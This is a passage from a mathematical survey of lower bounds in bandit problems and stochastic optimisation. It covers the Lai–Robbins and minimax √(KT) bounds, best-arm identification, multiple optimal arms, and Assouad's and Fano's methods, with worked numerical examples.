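The remaining case is that the algorithm pulls arm 2 fewer than m times and L exceeds (1 − ε/2) log T. Each term of L has mean D under ν, so a sum of m terms is close to mD = (1 − ε) log T. By the law of large numbers, the probability that any partial sum up to the m-th exceeds (1 − ε/2) log T goes to zero. The proof has to cover every partial sum because the algorithm may choose when to stop pulling arm 2 based on the rewards.

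Together these steps give P(N₂(T) < m) → 0, so E[N₂(T)] is at least (1 − o(1)) · m. The bound is about 40 log T with λ = 0.61 and 48 log T with λ = 0.601, and it approaches 49 log T as λ falls to 0.6 and ε to zero. This is stronger than a bound on the average, because the algorithm makes at least nearly this many pulls on almost every run.

At T = 10,000, the same steps give no useful bound. With λ = 0.61 and ε = 0.2, m is 297 and the transfer multiplies probabilities by 10,000^0.9 ≈ 3,981. The bound on P(C) would fall to one half only if the algorithm pulled arm 1 at most 1.2 times on average in 10,000 rounds of ν′, and no algorithm can tell means of 0.60 and 0.61 apart that quickly. Later authors shortened the proof to a few lines with an inequality that needs no event like C.

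### What consistency contributes

The proof requires the algorithm to do well on ν′ but not on ν. Lai and Robbins prove their bound on the pulls of an arm by assuming only that the algorithm does well on instances where that arm is the unique best. An algorithm pulls a bad arm 49 log T times so that it does well on those other instances.

If the algorithm may do worse on them, the bound falls in proportion. Suppose its regret on ν′ can be as large as a constant times T^b for a fixed b between 0 and 1. Then P′(C) is of order T^{b−1} and can absorb a transfer factor of only about T^{1−b}. The same steps give

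E[N₂(T)] ≥ (1 − b − o(1)) · log T / kl(0.5, 0.6).

An algorithm with regret of order √T on ν′ might therefore pull arm 2 only 24.5 log T times on ν. At b = 1 the bound is zero, as it must be, because the condition then allows the algorithm that always plays arm 1. Requiring regret to grow more slowly than every positive power of T gives the full constant.

### General reward distributions

With a one-parameter family, the alternative for a bad arm is easy to find, because only one distribution in the family has a given mean. In a larger class, many distributions have a mean just above μ*, and an algorithm that is consistent on the whole class has to guard against all of them. Burnetas and Katehakis (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Sequential Allocation Problems*, therefore replaced the single divergence by the smallest one. For a class 𝒟 of possible reward distributions, define

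K_inf(ν_a, μ*, 𝒟) = inf { KL(ν_a, ν′_a) : ν′_a in 𝒟, mean of ν′_a > μ* }.

The bound then becomes

liminf_{T→∞} R_T(ν) / log T ≥ Σ_{a: μ_a < μ*} (μ* − μ_a) / K_inf(ν_a, μ*, 𝒟).

The proof is unchanged, except that arm a's distribution in ν′ nearly attains the infimum. Burnetas and Katehakis needed mild conditions on the class, which Garivier and colleagues later removed. K_inf also governs tests of power one when the null hypothesis is that the arm's mean exceeds μ*.

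The bound depends on what the learner knows as well as on the true distributions. Suppose the rewards are normal with variance 1 and the gap is 3. If the learner knows the variance, K_inf = 3²/2 = 4.5, and the bound is 0.22 log T pulls of the worse arm. If the learner doesn't know the variance, an alternative can raise both the mean and the variance, which makes the low rewards more likely under the alternative than if only the mean rose. K_inf is reached when the alternative's variance is 1 + 3² = 10, and it falls to ½ log 10 ≈ 1.15. The bound rises to 0.87 log T pulls, about four times as many.

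At the other extreme, the class may contain no alternative. If one Bernoulli arm always gives a reward of 1, no other arm can have a higher mean, so K_inf is infinite and the bound is zero. A learner can achieve bounded regret in this case by staying with each arm until it first fails, then moving to the next. Each bad arm adds at most 1 to the expected regret, whatever the horizon. If every arm fails, the learner can switch to an ordinary bandit algorithm, so it remains consistent on the whole class.

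### Structured problems

The argument so far assumes that one arm can change without affecting the others. In many problems the arms are related, for example because similar doses of a drug have similar effects. A pull of one arm then gives information about others, and raising the mean of a single arm may produce an instance the learner already knows is impossible.

Graves and Lai (1997), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Choice of Control Laws in Controlled Markov-Chains*, found the right bound in a setting that also includes states. Bandits are the special case in which, as Balsubramani puts it, the arms are control laws that ignore the state. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, wrote out this case as an optimisation. Let η_a log T be the number of pulls of arm a, and Δ_a = μ* − μ_a its gap. If the best arm is unique, every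 consistent algorithm satisfies liminf R_T(ν)/log T ≥ C(ν), where C(ν) is the smallest value of

Σ_a η_a Δ_a, subject to Σ_a η_a KL(ν_a, ν′_a) ≥ 1 for every confusing ν′, with all η_a ≥ 0.

An instance ν′ is confusing if it belongs to the class, has a different best arm from ν, and gives the best arm of ν the same reward distribution as ν does. The last condition is needed because a good learner pulls the best arm of ν nearly T times without incurring regret, and so would soon detect any change in that arm's distribution. To detect a change confined to the other arms, the learner has to pull them, which adds regret.

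Each constraint comes from applying the change-of-measure argument to one ν′. The log-likelihood ratio now has terms from several arms, and its mean must reach about log T. Chernoff's theory leads to the same kind of calculation when observations have unequal costs. Here the cost of an observation is the gap of the arm pulled.

A small case can be solved by hand. Suppose five doses of a drug cure patients with probabilities 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the doctor knows that the cure rate increases with the dose up to some best dose and then falls. Dose 3 is the best, so its cure rate is still 0.6 in every confusing alternative.

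One alternative raises only the cure rate of dose 2, to just above 0.6. The rates still rise and then fall, so the doctor cannot exclude this alternative in advance. Ruling it out requires η₂ ≥ 1/kl(0.5, 0.6) ≈ 49, and by symmetry η₄ ≥ 49. Raising only the rate of dose 1 would make the first three rates 0.61, 0.5 and 0.6, which the doctor already knows is impossible because they fall and then rise. If dose 1 were the best, the rates would have to fall from dose 1 to dose 3, so the rate of dose 2 would also be above 0.6. The 49 log T pulls of dose 2 already rule this out.

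The solution is therefore η₂ = η₄ = 49 and η₁ = η₅ = 0, with a regret of 9.8 log T. Without knowledge of the curve's shape, doses 1 and 5 would each add 2.5 log T, for a total of 14.7 log T. Combes and colleagues give the general rule that, in such problems, only the two neighbours of the best arm need a number of pulls that grows like log T, however many arms there are.

Other structures can make it worth pulling an arm that is obviously bad. Suppose arms A, B and C have mean rewards u, v and 0.95u + 0.1v, where u and v are unknown, and the rewards are normal with variance 1. The true values are u = 1 and v = 0, so the means are 1, 0 and 0.95. Confusing alternatives keep u = 1, and C overtakes A once v exceeds 0.5. At v = 0.5 the two worse arms compare as follows.

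| | Gap | Divergence per pull | Regret if this arm supplies all the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm B | 1 | 0.125 | 8 log T |
| Arm C | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 40 log T |

A pull of B adds 20 times as much regret as a pull of C but gives 100 times as much information about v. Regret is therefore lowest when the algorithm pulls B 8 log T times and C hardly ever, even though B is clearly the worst arm and C is the only other arm that could plausibly be the best.

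Many bandit algorithms are optimistic: they pull the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Such an algorithm largely stops pulling B after about 2 log T pulls, when B no longer looks as if it could be the best arm. It must then learn whatever else it needs about v from C, and its regret ends up above 30 log T. Thompson sampling instead draws a plausible instance at random and plays the best arm in that instance. Combes and colleagues cite a proof that neither method can attain C(ν) in every linear problem of this kind. Their own algorithm solves the optimisation for its current estimates of the means, then pulls whichever arm is furthest behind its prescribed share. Its regret matches C(ν) log T to leading order. *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) pursued the same leading constant with explicit control of the smaller terms at finite T.

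### When the learner knows almost nothing about the rewards

K_inf shrinks as the class grows, and it can reach zero. Suppose a bad arm always pays 0.5, the best mean is 0.6, and the learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and M. An alternative can pay M with a small probability q and 0.5 otherwise. Its mean reaches 0.6 when q = 0.1/(M − 0.5), and its divergence from the true arm is −log(1 − q). For M = 1, the lower bound is 4.5 log T pulls of the bad arm. For M = 100, it is 995 log T, because an arm that has paid 0.5 every time could still pay 100 on rare occasions.

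If the learner knows that rewards are bounded but doesn't know the bound M, the alternative can have an arbitrarily large M. K_inf is then zero, so no consistent algorithm can keep its regret within a constant times log T. In *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026) study the larger class of all light-tailed distributions, whose tails fall off at least exponentially, again with unknown scale. Logarithmic regret is impossible there for the same reason, but any faster growth rate, such as log T · log log T, is attainable.

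Their algorithm uses a schedule g(t) that grows faster than log t. If any arm has been pulled fewer than g(t) times, the algorithm pulls one such arm. Otherwise it pulls the arm that looks best based on the observed rewards, with an optional allowance for uncertainty. Its expected regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant that depends on the instance.

The forced pulls are necessary because confidence bounds computed only from observed rewards can fail. For example, one arm might always give a reward of 1, while another usually gives 0 but occasionally gives a large reward. If the second arm's first reward is 0, its upper bound can be 0 too, and the learner then never tries it again, even if its mean is 2.

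Gupta and colleagues also use a change of measure to bound the probability of a disastrous run. Take two normal arms with variance σ², where arm 1 is better by Δ. This time the alternative ν′ lowers the best arm, so that arm 1 is worse than arm 2 by Δ′. An algorithm with low regret on ν′ plays arm 2 almost all the time there. The divergence from its history under ν′ to its history under ν is

E′[N₁(T)] · (Δ + Δ′)² / (2σ²),

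so by the data processing inequality it must also play arm 2 almost all the time under ν with probability of at least roughly exp of minus this number. In such a run, arm 1 happens to look bad in its few pulls and the learner wrongly abandons it.

If the algorithm pulls a worse arm about g(T) times, letting Δ′ shrink to zero shows that the regret exceeds any given fraction of its maximum, ΔT, with probability at least about exp(−g(T) Δ²/(2σ²)). Gupta and colleagues prove that their algorithm attains this exponent for choices of g(T) such as (log T)², so no other algorithm with the same g(T) can make such large regret less likely, to leading order in the exponent.

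The same inequality shows a weakness of algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins bound. They pull arm 1 only about 2σ² log T/Δ′² times on ν′, so the probability of a disastrous run under ν is at least about T^{−(1 + Δ/Δ′)²}. A large Δ′ brings the exponent close to −1. This agrees with a theorem of Fan and Glynn, which Gupta and colleagues cite, that the probability of regret above x falls only like 1/x for such algorithms. Increasing the exploration in KL-UCB by a factor of 1 + b improves this to x^{−(1+b)}, and a schedule that grows faster than log t makes the probability fall faster than any power of x.

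## Worst-case bounds for bandits, 1995 to 2004

The Lai–Robbins theorem applies to a fixed instance as the number of rounds grows to infinity, so it gives no bound for a game of a given length. In a game of T rounds, the hardest instances have gaps just too small to detect in time. A learner needs about 1/Δ² pulls to detect a gap of Δ between two arms. It detects much larger gaps quickly, and much smaller gaps add little regret even if it never detects them. With K arms there are only T/K pulls per arm on average, so the worst gap is about √(K/T), and missing it for T rounds adds about √(KT) to the regret. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this estimate gives a gap of 0.03 and a regret of about 300, up to a constant factor.

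But an algorithm need not divide its pulls equally, so to turn the estimate into a theorem, we need to know how much information an arbitrary algorithm gathers.

### The divergence decomposition

KL divergence obeys a chain rule. If P and P′ are two joint distributions of a pair (X, Y), then

KL(P, P′) = KL(P_X, P′_X) + E_P[ KL(P_{Y|X}, P′_{Y|X}) ],

where P_X is the distribution of X and P_{Y|X} is the distribution of Y given X. The proof writes p(x, y) as p(x) · p(y|x), does the same for p′, splits the logarithm of the ratio into two terms and averages each under P. In the coding interpretation that Koehler uses, the extra message length from a wrong code is the same whether we encode the pair at once or first X and then Y.

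Now build up a bandit history one round at a time. Round t adds the arm a_t and its reward to the record. As in the Lai–Robbins proof, the algorithm's choice of arm cancels and adds nothing to the divergence. If the algorithm picks arm a, the reward adds KL(ν_a, ν′_a). Round t therefore adds

Σ_a P(a_t = a) · KL(ν_a, ν′_a),

where P is the distribution under ν. Summing over the rounds gives the divergence decomposition, which has the same form as the identity for Chernoff's experiments. Here P and P′ stand for the distributions of the whole history:

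KL(P, P′) = Σ_a E_ν[N_a(T)] · KL(ν_a, ν′_a).

For example, suppose three coins are all fair under ν but have biases 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55 under ν′. If an algorithm tosses them 700, 200 and 100 times on average under ν, the total divergence is 700 × 0 + 200 × 0.0204 + 100 × 0.0050 ≈ 4.6. For these average counts, the order of the tosses and the rule that chose them do not affect the total.

The formula uses only the average number of times each arm is pulled under ν, so we can calculate how well the data separate the two instances without analyzing how the algorithm behaves on ν′.

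### The √(KT) proof

Fix any algorithm and any number of rounds T. The rewards are normal with variance 1. In the reference instance ν, arm 1 has mean Δ and every other arm has mean 0. The value of Δ is chosen at the end of the proof.

Run the algorithm on ν and look at the K − 1 arms with mean 0. Their average numbers of pulls sum to at most T, so at least one of them, arm j, has

E_ν[N_j(T)] ≤ T/(K − 1).

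The alternative ν′ raises the mean of arm j from 0 to 2Δ and leaves the other arms alone. Arm j is now the best, ahead of arm 1 by Δ and of the rest by 2Δ. The two instances differ only in arm j, and one pull of it has divergence (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ². By the divergence decomposition,

KL(P, P′) ≤ 2Δ² T/(K − 1).

Let A be the event that the algorithm plays arm j in more than half of the rounds. Under ν, this wastes at least T/2 rounds at a cost of Δ each. Under ν′, failing to do so wastes at least T/2 rounds at a cost of at least Δ each. Hence

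R_T(ν) ≥ (ΔT/2) · P(A) and R_T(ν′) ≥ (ΔT/2) · P′(Aᶜ).

Adding the two and applying the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives

R_T(ν) + R_T(ν′) ≥ (ΔT/4) · exp( −2Δ² T/(K − 1) ).

The right-hand side is largest at Δ = ½√((K − 1)/T), where the exponent is −½. The larger of the two regrets is at least half the sum, so

max( R_T(ν), R_T(ν′) ) ≥ (e^{−1/2}/16) · √((K − 1)T) ≈ 0.038 √((K − 1)T).

This is of order √(KT), as required.

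With K = 10 and T = 10,000, the gap is Δ = 0.015. Under ν, some arm j receives at most 1,111 pulls on average. Each pull adds 0.00045 to the divergence, so the total is at most 0.5, and P(A) and P′(Aᶜ) sum to at least 0.303. The regret is at least 75 when A occurs under P or Aᶜ occurs under P′, so the two expected regrets sum to at least 22.7, and the larger is at least 11.4.

With many arms, the regret occurs mostly under ν′. By Markov's inequality, the algorithm plays arm j in more than half the rounds under ν with probability at most 2/(K − 1). The history has a similar distribution under ν′, so the algorithm usually plays arm j in at most half the rounds there too, even though arm j is now the best arm.

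### Why the alternative depends on the algorithm

The choice of arm j depends on the algorithm's behaviour on ν. The best arm in the alternative may be arm 10 for an algorithm that favours low-numbered arms and arm 4 for another. A minimax lower bound allows the alternative to depend on the algorithm in this way. Later work developed a general method from the same steps of fixing a reference instance and then choosing an alternative to suit the algorithm.

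Suppose instead that we fix the pair in advance and always raise arm 2. We then know only that arm 2 is pulled at most T times, so the divergence can be as large as 2Δ²T. The best choice of gap falls to 1/(2√T), and the bound becomes 0.038√T. For 10,000 rounds this is 3.8 instead of 11.4, and it does not depend on the number of arms.

A proof that uses only that fixed pair of instances cannot recover the factor √K. Arm 1 is best in one instance and arm 2 in the other, so an algorithm can ignore the remaining arms and treat the problem as a two-armed bandit, with regret of order √T. This algorithm would fail if arm 7 were the best, but the pair includes no such instance.

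The gap also has to shrink as T grows. With Δ fixed at 0.015 and K = 10, the lower bound on the larger regret rises from 11.4 at 10,000 rounds to 13.8 at 20,000, then falls to 1.3 at 100,000, when the learner has had time to find the best arm. Because the theorem uses a different instance for each T, it does not contradict the logarithmic regret that good algorithms achieve on each fixed instance.

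### The original theorem and its constant

Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire arrived at the theorem from a harder problem, in which an adversary may set the rewards in any way it likes. They posed this problem in a 1995 conference paper, *Gambling in a rigged casino*. Their journal paper, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), proves that for every K ≥ 2 and every T, some distribution of rewards between 0 and 1 forces every algorithm to have an expected regret of at least

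(1/20) · min( √(KT), T ).

For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 16. The minimum with T covers games with fewer rounds than arms, where the learner cannot try every arm once.

Their reference instance has no good arm: all K arms are fair coins. Each alternative gives one arm a bias of ½ + ε. Because the arms are equal under the reference, no algorithm has any regret there, and the reference serves only to measure where the algorithm spends its pulls. In the version of the proof that Garivier and colleagues give, k is the arm with the fewest expected pulls, at most T/K. Pinsker's inequality limits how much more often the algorithm can pull arm k after the change:

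E_ν′[N_k(T)] ≤ T/K + (T/2) · √( (T/K) · log(1/(1 − 4ε²)) ).

Every other pull under ν′ adds ε to the regret. Setting ε = ¼√(K/T), or ε = ¼ if T is smaller than K, then gives the theorem.

With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.0079. The neglected arm gets at most 1,000 pulls on average under the reference, so the total variation distance is at most about 0.25. It therefore gets at most 3,500 pulls on average under the alternative. Each of the other 6,500 pulls adds 0.0079 to the regret, for a total of at least 51. The general bound, with its constant of 1/20, gives only 16 because it must also hold for K = 2, where the least-pulled arm can take half of all pulls. Garivier and colleagues note that 1/20 can be replaced by 1/8.

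Auer and colleagues drew the good arm at random before play began and averaged the regret over the K possibilities. This gives the same formula as choosing the least-pulled arm, because the average number of pulls per arm under the reference is exactly T/K. It also gives a single distribution over instances that is hard for every algorithm and can be chosen without inspecting the algorithm. The argument still compares the reference with all K alternatives, so it keeps the factor √K that is lost when only a fixed pair is compared.

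The theorem shows that bandits are harder than problems in which the learner sees the rewards of all arms after each round. Earlier results for those problems already implied a lower bound of order √(T log K) for bandits. The theorem replaces the factor √(log K) with √K, which for 1,000 arms is an increase from 2.6 to 32. If a bandit algorithm's regret bound grows with K only as a power of log K, the bound must therefore be at least linear in T.

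Auer and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3, has expected regret of at most 2.63√(KT log K) against any rewards, which is about 1,260 in the example. The upper and lower bounds therefore differed by a large constant factor and by a factor of √(log K), and the 2002 paper left the √(log K) gap as an open problem. Koehler notes that a later algorithm, MOSS, has regret of order √(KT) for random rewards, so the lower bound has the right dependence on K and T.

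### Finding an arm that is nearly the best

The same kind of hard instance also gives a lower bound on the time needed to identify a good arm. In *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) considered algorithms that decide when to stop sampling and then output an arm. On every instance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean of that arm must be less than ε below the best mean. Without the tolerance ε, two almost equal arms could require arbitrarily many pulls.

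Even-Dar and co-authors had already shown in 2002 that a number of pulls of order

(K/ε²) · log(1/δ)

is enough. Their algorithm is called median elimination. Their matching lower bound held only for δ above 1/K, so it left open whether very high confidence really costs so much with many arms. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved a lower bound of the same order for arbitrarily small δ.

In their reference instance, one coin has bias ½ + ε and the other K − 1 are fair. An alternative raises one of the fair coins, coin j, to ½ + 2ε. The algorithm must name the good coin under the reference and coin j under the alternative. Suppose that under the reference it tosses coin j at most

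t* = log(1/(4δ)) / (400 ε²)

times on average. Three events are then each likely under the reference:

- The algorithm tosses coin j at most 4t* times. By Markov's inequality, this has probability at least ¾.
- Throughout those tosses, the number of heads stays within √(t* log(1/(4δ))) of half the tosses. Kolmogorov's inequality, which bounds the largest deviation of a running sum, gives this a probability above ¾.
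- The algorithm names the good coin. This has probability at least 1 − δ, which is also above ¾.

All three happen together with probability above ¼. If coin j has landed h heads and g tails, the history is

(1 − 16ε²)^h · (1 − 4ε)^{g−h}

times as probable under the alternative as under the reference. When the three events happen, h and g − h are small enough to keep this ratio at or above 4δ. The algorithm therefore names the wrong coin under the alternative with probability greater than 4δ × ¼ = δ, which its guarantee forbids. So it must toss each of the K − 1 fair coins more than t* times on average.

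The √(KT) proof averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over all histories and uses the divergence decomposition to write that average in terms of expected pulls. Mannor and Tsitsiklis instead bound the ratio itself on typical histories, much as Lai and Robbins did. They must therefore control the random number of tosses and the random number of heads separately, and both steps weaken the bound by constant factors.

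In return they obtain the factor log(1/δ), and they remark that bounds derived from Auer and colleagues' proof do not seem tight enough to include it. As in the problem with two coins, the looseness comes from Pinsker's inequality, not from KL divergence. If we apply data processing to the event that the algorithm names the good coin, as in Wald's lower bound, we find that each fair coin needs at least kl(1 − δ, δ)/kl(½, ½ + 2ε) tosses on average. With 10 coins, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, this is 338 tosses per fair coin, or about 3,040 in all. The typical-history argument, with its constant of 400, gives a lower bound of 5.5 tosses per fair coin, or 50 in all.

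### Which instances the bound covers

The bound so far concerns one unfavourable instance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved a version for each instance whose biases are all at most ½. When δ is small enough, the expected number of tosses is at least a constant times

( (m − 1)/ε² + Σ_a 1/(μ* − μ_a)² ) · log(1/(8δ)),

where m is the number of coins less than ε below the best, and the sum runs over the other coins. Both parts leave out coins with a bias below a threshold fixed in advance, on which the constant depends, and coins with a bias below about 0.59(μ* + ε).

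Suppose five coins have biases 0.5, 0.495, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2, the tolerance ε is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.25. The two leading coins together contribute 10,000 to the bracket, the coin at 0.45 contributes 400 and the coin at 0.4 contributes 100. The coin at 0.2 is below the threshold, so it contributes nothing. Most of the bound comes from the two leading coins, even though either would be an acceptable answer. The algorithm still has to toss them to be sure that neither is better than the other by more than ε.

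Another theorem extends the bound to biases above ½, but its constant shrinks as the allowed biases approach 1. This is unavoidable because, if the best coin always lands heads, about (1/ε) · log(K/δ) tosses of each coin are enough to find one that has never landed tails and is nearly as good. The number of tosses needed then no longer grows as 1/ε².

The cost also falls when the learner knows the list of biases but not which coin has which. The expected number of tosses is then only of order

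(1/ε²) · (K + log(1/δ)).

For 1,000 coins and δ = 10⁻⁶, the factor multiplying 1/ε² drops from about 13,800 to about 1,014. Mannor and Tsitsiklis's procedure finds a promising coin with moderate confidence, which takes order K/ε² tosses. It then tests that coin alone until the error probability is at most δ, and starts again if the coin fails. A learner who knows the best bias can recognise a good coin without checking the others. The lower-bound proof used an alternative instance in which a fair coin's bias was raised above every bias in the reference instance, and a learner who knows the list of biases can rule out that alternative from the start.

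This saving applies only to the average number of tosses. If the number must stay below a fixed limit on every run, that limit has to be of order (K/ε²) · log(1/δ), even when the learner knows the list.

### When several arms are optimal

All of these hard instances have a single best arm. Many practical problems have several equally good answers, as when a shopper would be happy with any of a dozen products, and finding one of them should be easier. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, determined the minimax regret when exactly A of the K arms are optimal and the learner knows A. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

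(K − A)/√(KA) · √T.

Earlier work had an upper bound of order √(KT/A), which is close to this rate when A is small but far above it when nearly all arms are optimal. The two rates compare as follows for K = 100 and T = 10,000, without constants and logarithms.

| Optimal arms out of 100 | Minimax rate | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 285 | 316 |
| 50 | 71 | 141 |
| 90 | 11 | 105 |
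| 99 | 1.0 | 101 |

The algorithm is the same as in the earlier work. It chooses a few arms at random and runs MOSS on only those. With 99 optimal arms out of 100, two arms are enough. The bad arm is one of them with probability 2%, and regret, of order √T, occurs only in that case. The earlier analysis counted regret of order √T in every run. The average regret is low, but some runs still have high regret, and Ji and colleagues prove that any algorithm matching the new rate must have regret of order √T, up to logarithms, with a probability that does not vanish.

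For A up to K/4, the lower bound follows from the √(KT) proof with groups of arms in place of single arms. The reference instance has A good arms. Among the others, the A arms that the algorithm pulls least together receive at most AT/(K − A) pulls on average. These arms are the best in the second instance. The gap can then be of order √(K/(AT)), which gives regret of order √(KT/A).

This construction fails once A exceeds K/2, because any two sets of A arms then overlap. Any two instances therefore share an optimal arm, and an algorithm that always plays that arm has no regret on either. Like Auer and colleagues, Ji and colleagues start from a reference in which all arms are equal, but they make arms worse instead of better. Under the reference, some group of K − A arms receives at least a share (K − A)/K of the pulls. The alternative lowers the means of that group by about 1/√T, up to a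 logarithmic factor. This change is too small to detect reliably in T rounds, so the algorithm keeps pulling those arms.

The last step needs a multiplicative change of measure, because the lowered arms may receive only a small share of the pulls under the reference, such as 1% when 99 of 100 arms are optimal. Ji and colleagues use a version for averages,

E_P[X] ≤ e^γ · E_P′[X] + b · P(L > γ),

which holds for any quantity X between 0 and b. Here X is the number of pulls of the lowered arms, b is T, P is the reference and L is the log-likelihood ratio. They choose the gap so that γ is at most 3 and the last probability is at most 1/K². The share of pulls can then shrink by a factor of about 20, apart from a loss of at most T/K² pulls, but it cannot vanish.

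The learner also needs to know A, at least roughly. An algorithm that is nearly optimal for A optimal arms must neglect many arms, so it may miss the optimal ones if there are only B of them and B is much smaller than A. Ji and colleagues prove that on some instance with B optimal arms, its regret exceeds the minimax rate for B by a factor of about √(A/B), again up to logarithms. An algorithm tuned for 100 optimal arms can therefore have about ten times the necessary worst-case regret when only one arm is optimal.

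## Comparing many hypotheses at once, 2008 to 2012

The proofs for K-armed bandits compare a reference instance with one alternative at a time, which measures how hard it is to settle a single question. If a learner has d separate things to find out, the resulting bound can be too small by a factor of d.

The loss appears even in a problem with no actions to choose. Suppose the mean of a normal distribution is a list of d unknown numbers, each of n samples adds independent noise of variance σ² to every number, and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors. The sample mean has an expected penalty of dσ²/n. For any two candidate means, a rule that knows the pair and reports the likelier one has an expected penalty of at most about 0.66σ²/n, however far apart they are, because distant candidates are easy to tell apart and confusing close ones adds little penalty. So an argument that uses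 only one pair cannot prove a lower bound above 0.66σ²/n. For d = 100, that is about 1/150 of the sample mean's expected penalty.

### Assouad's lemma

Patrice Assouad's lemma of 1983 places one instance at each corner of a d-dimensional cube, so that a list θ of d signs identifies each instance. Suppose every sign that the learner gets wrong costs at least Δ, and write θ⁽ⁱ⁾ for θ with its i-th sign flipped. The expected loss, averaged over all 2^d corners, is then at least

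(Δ/2) · Σ_i [ average over θ of 1 − TV(P_θ, P_θ⁽ⁱ⁾) ].

The proof applies Le Cam's two-point method d times. For each coordinate i, the corners form pairs that differ only in sign i. In each pair, the two probabilities of getting that sign wrong sum to at least 1 − TV, so their average is at least (1 − TV)/2. Summing these bounds over the coordinates gives the lemma.

In the normal example, let each coordinate of the mean be ±σ/(2√n). Neighbouring corners then differ by the same amount as the two candidates did when the mean was a single number, where the bound was σ²/(16n). The lemma adds up d of these bounds to give dσ²/(16n). Opposite corners have divergence d/2, so they are easy to tell apart when d is 100, but the lemma only requires neighbours to be hard to tell apart.

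### Fano's inequality

Robert Fano's inequality covers problems in which the loss does not split into coordinates. Draw an index M uniformly from 1 to N, and let P_i be the distribution of the data under instance i and P̄ the average of the N distributions. The mutual information between M and the data is

I(M; data) = (1/N) Σ_i KL(P_i, P̄).

It is zero if the data have the same distribution under every instance, and it never exceeds log N. Fano's inequality says that any guess M̂ based on the data satisfies

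P(M̂ ≠ M) ≥ 1 − ( I(M; data) + log 2 ) / log N.

The proof compares the real situation with one in which the data are drawn from P̄ independently of M. In the second situation, the guess M̂ is right with probability exactly 1/N. Applying the data-processing inequality to the event M̂ = M gives kl(P(M̂ = M), 1/N) ≤ I(M; data). The left-hand side is at least P(M̂ = M) · log N − log 2, and rearranging gives the result.

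Identifying the correct instance among 1,024 with probability 90% therefore requires mutual information of at least 5.5. For N = 2 the inequality is trivial, but a sharper version gives I(M; data) ≥ log 2 − h(δ) when the error probability is δ ≤ ½, where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1−δ) log(1−δ).

The divergence from P_i to an average is at most the average of the divergences, so I(M; data) is at most the largest divergence between any two of the instances. A bound on loss also requires a separation condition, which is that no single answer has a loss below ε on two different instances. Neighbouring corners of a cube fail this condition because nearly the same answer suits both. The usual remedy is to keep only corners that are far apart. The Varshamov–Gilbert bound, a counting argument, shows that there are more than 2^{d/8} corners of which any two differ in at least d/8 signs. The required information,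 log N, then grows in proportion to d, and Fano's inequality also gives a bound of order dσ²/n for the normal mean.

### Optimising with chosen queries

Researchers applied both methods to convex optimisation, where the learner chooses its data. The learner wants to minimise an unknown convex function f over a set. In each round it queries a point x and receives the slope of f at x, and sometimes also the value f(x), with random noise added. After T queries it names a point, and its error is the value of f at that point minus the minimum of f over the set. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin began studying this problem in the 1970s, but their lower bounds for noisy answers used contrived noise. In *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010) obtained such bounds from Fano's inequality, in most cases with Gaussian noise.

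They start by turning an optimiser into a test. Choose functions f₁, …, f_N, with minimum values f₁*, …, f_N*, such that for every pair i ≠ j and every point x

[f_i(x) − f_i*] + [f_j(x) − f_j*] ≥ 2ε.

No point then has an error below ε on two of the functions. If the unknown function is f_M, an observer can guess M by taking the function on which the learner's final point has the smallest error. A learner whose error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ makes this guess right at least as often, so Fano's inequality gives

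I(M; history) ≥ (1−δ) log N − log 2.

The other half of the proof limits what the queries can reveal. By the chain rule, the mutual information is a sum over rounds, and round t adds

I(M; x_t | past) + I(M; y_t | past, x_t),

where x_t is the query and y_t the answer. The learner computes x_t from the past without seeing M, so the first term is zero. This is the same cancellation as in a bandit history. The second term is at most the largest value of KL(P_{i,x}, P_{j,x}) over all pairs of functions and all points x, where P_{i,x} is the distribution of the answer to query x under f_i. If each coordinate of the slope has normal noise of variance σ², this divergence is ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖²/(2σ²). A noisy function value adds the squared difference of the values, also divided by 2σ².

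One example is minimising f(x) = ½(x − θ)² on the interval from 0 to 1, where each query returns a noisy value and slope. Two functions with minimisers ½ ± √(2ε) satisfy the separation condition, and the divergence between their answers to one query is at most 5ε/σ². For δ = 0.05, the two-instance version of Fano's inequality requires information of at least 0.495, so the learner needs at least 99 queries when σ = 1 and ε = 0.001. Without noise, one query is enough because the slope at 0 is −θ.

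In d dimensions, Raginsky and Rakhlin use the corners ξ_i from the Varshamov–Gilbert bound and the functions

f_i(x) = ε √(8/d) · ‖x − ξ_i‖

on the cube [−1, 1]^d. The slopes are short everywhere, so an answer that consists of a noisy slope has divergence at most 16ε²/(dσ²). The learner has to collect information of about (d/8) log 2, which takes a number of queries of order d²σ²/ε². For d = 1,000, σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the exact bound is about 510,000 queries.

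The best pair of functions gives a lower bound of only about 25,000 queries. The difference between the two functions must change by at least 4ε between their minimisers, which are at most 2√d apart, so their slopes must differ by at least 2ε/√d somewhere. A learner given the pair can query there and needs only order dσ²/ε² queries to tell the functions apart. Comparing many functions therefore raises the lower bound by a factor of d. Stochastic gradient descent, which takes a short step against the noisy slope after each query, attains the rate d²σ²/ε². If the learner also receives noisy values, Raginsky and Rakhlin's lower bound on the cube drops to order dσ²/ε², because the values of these functions differ much more than their slopes do.

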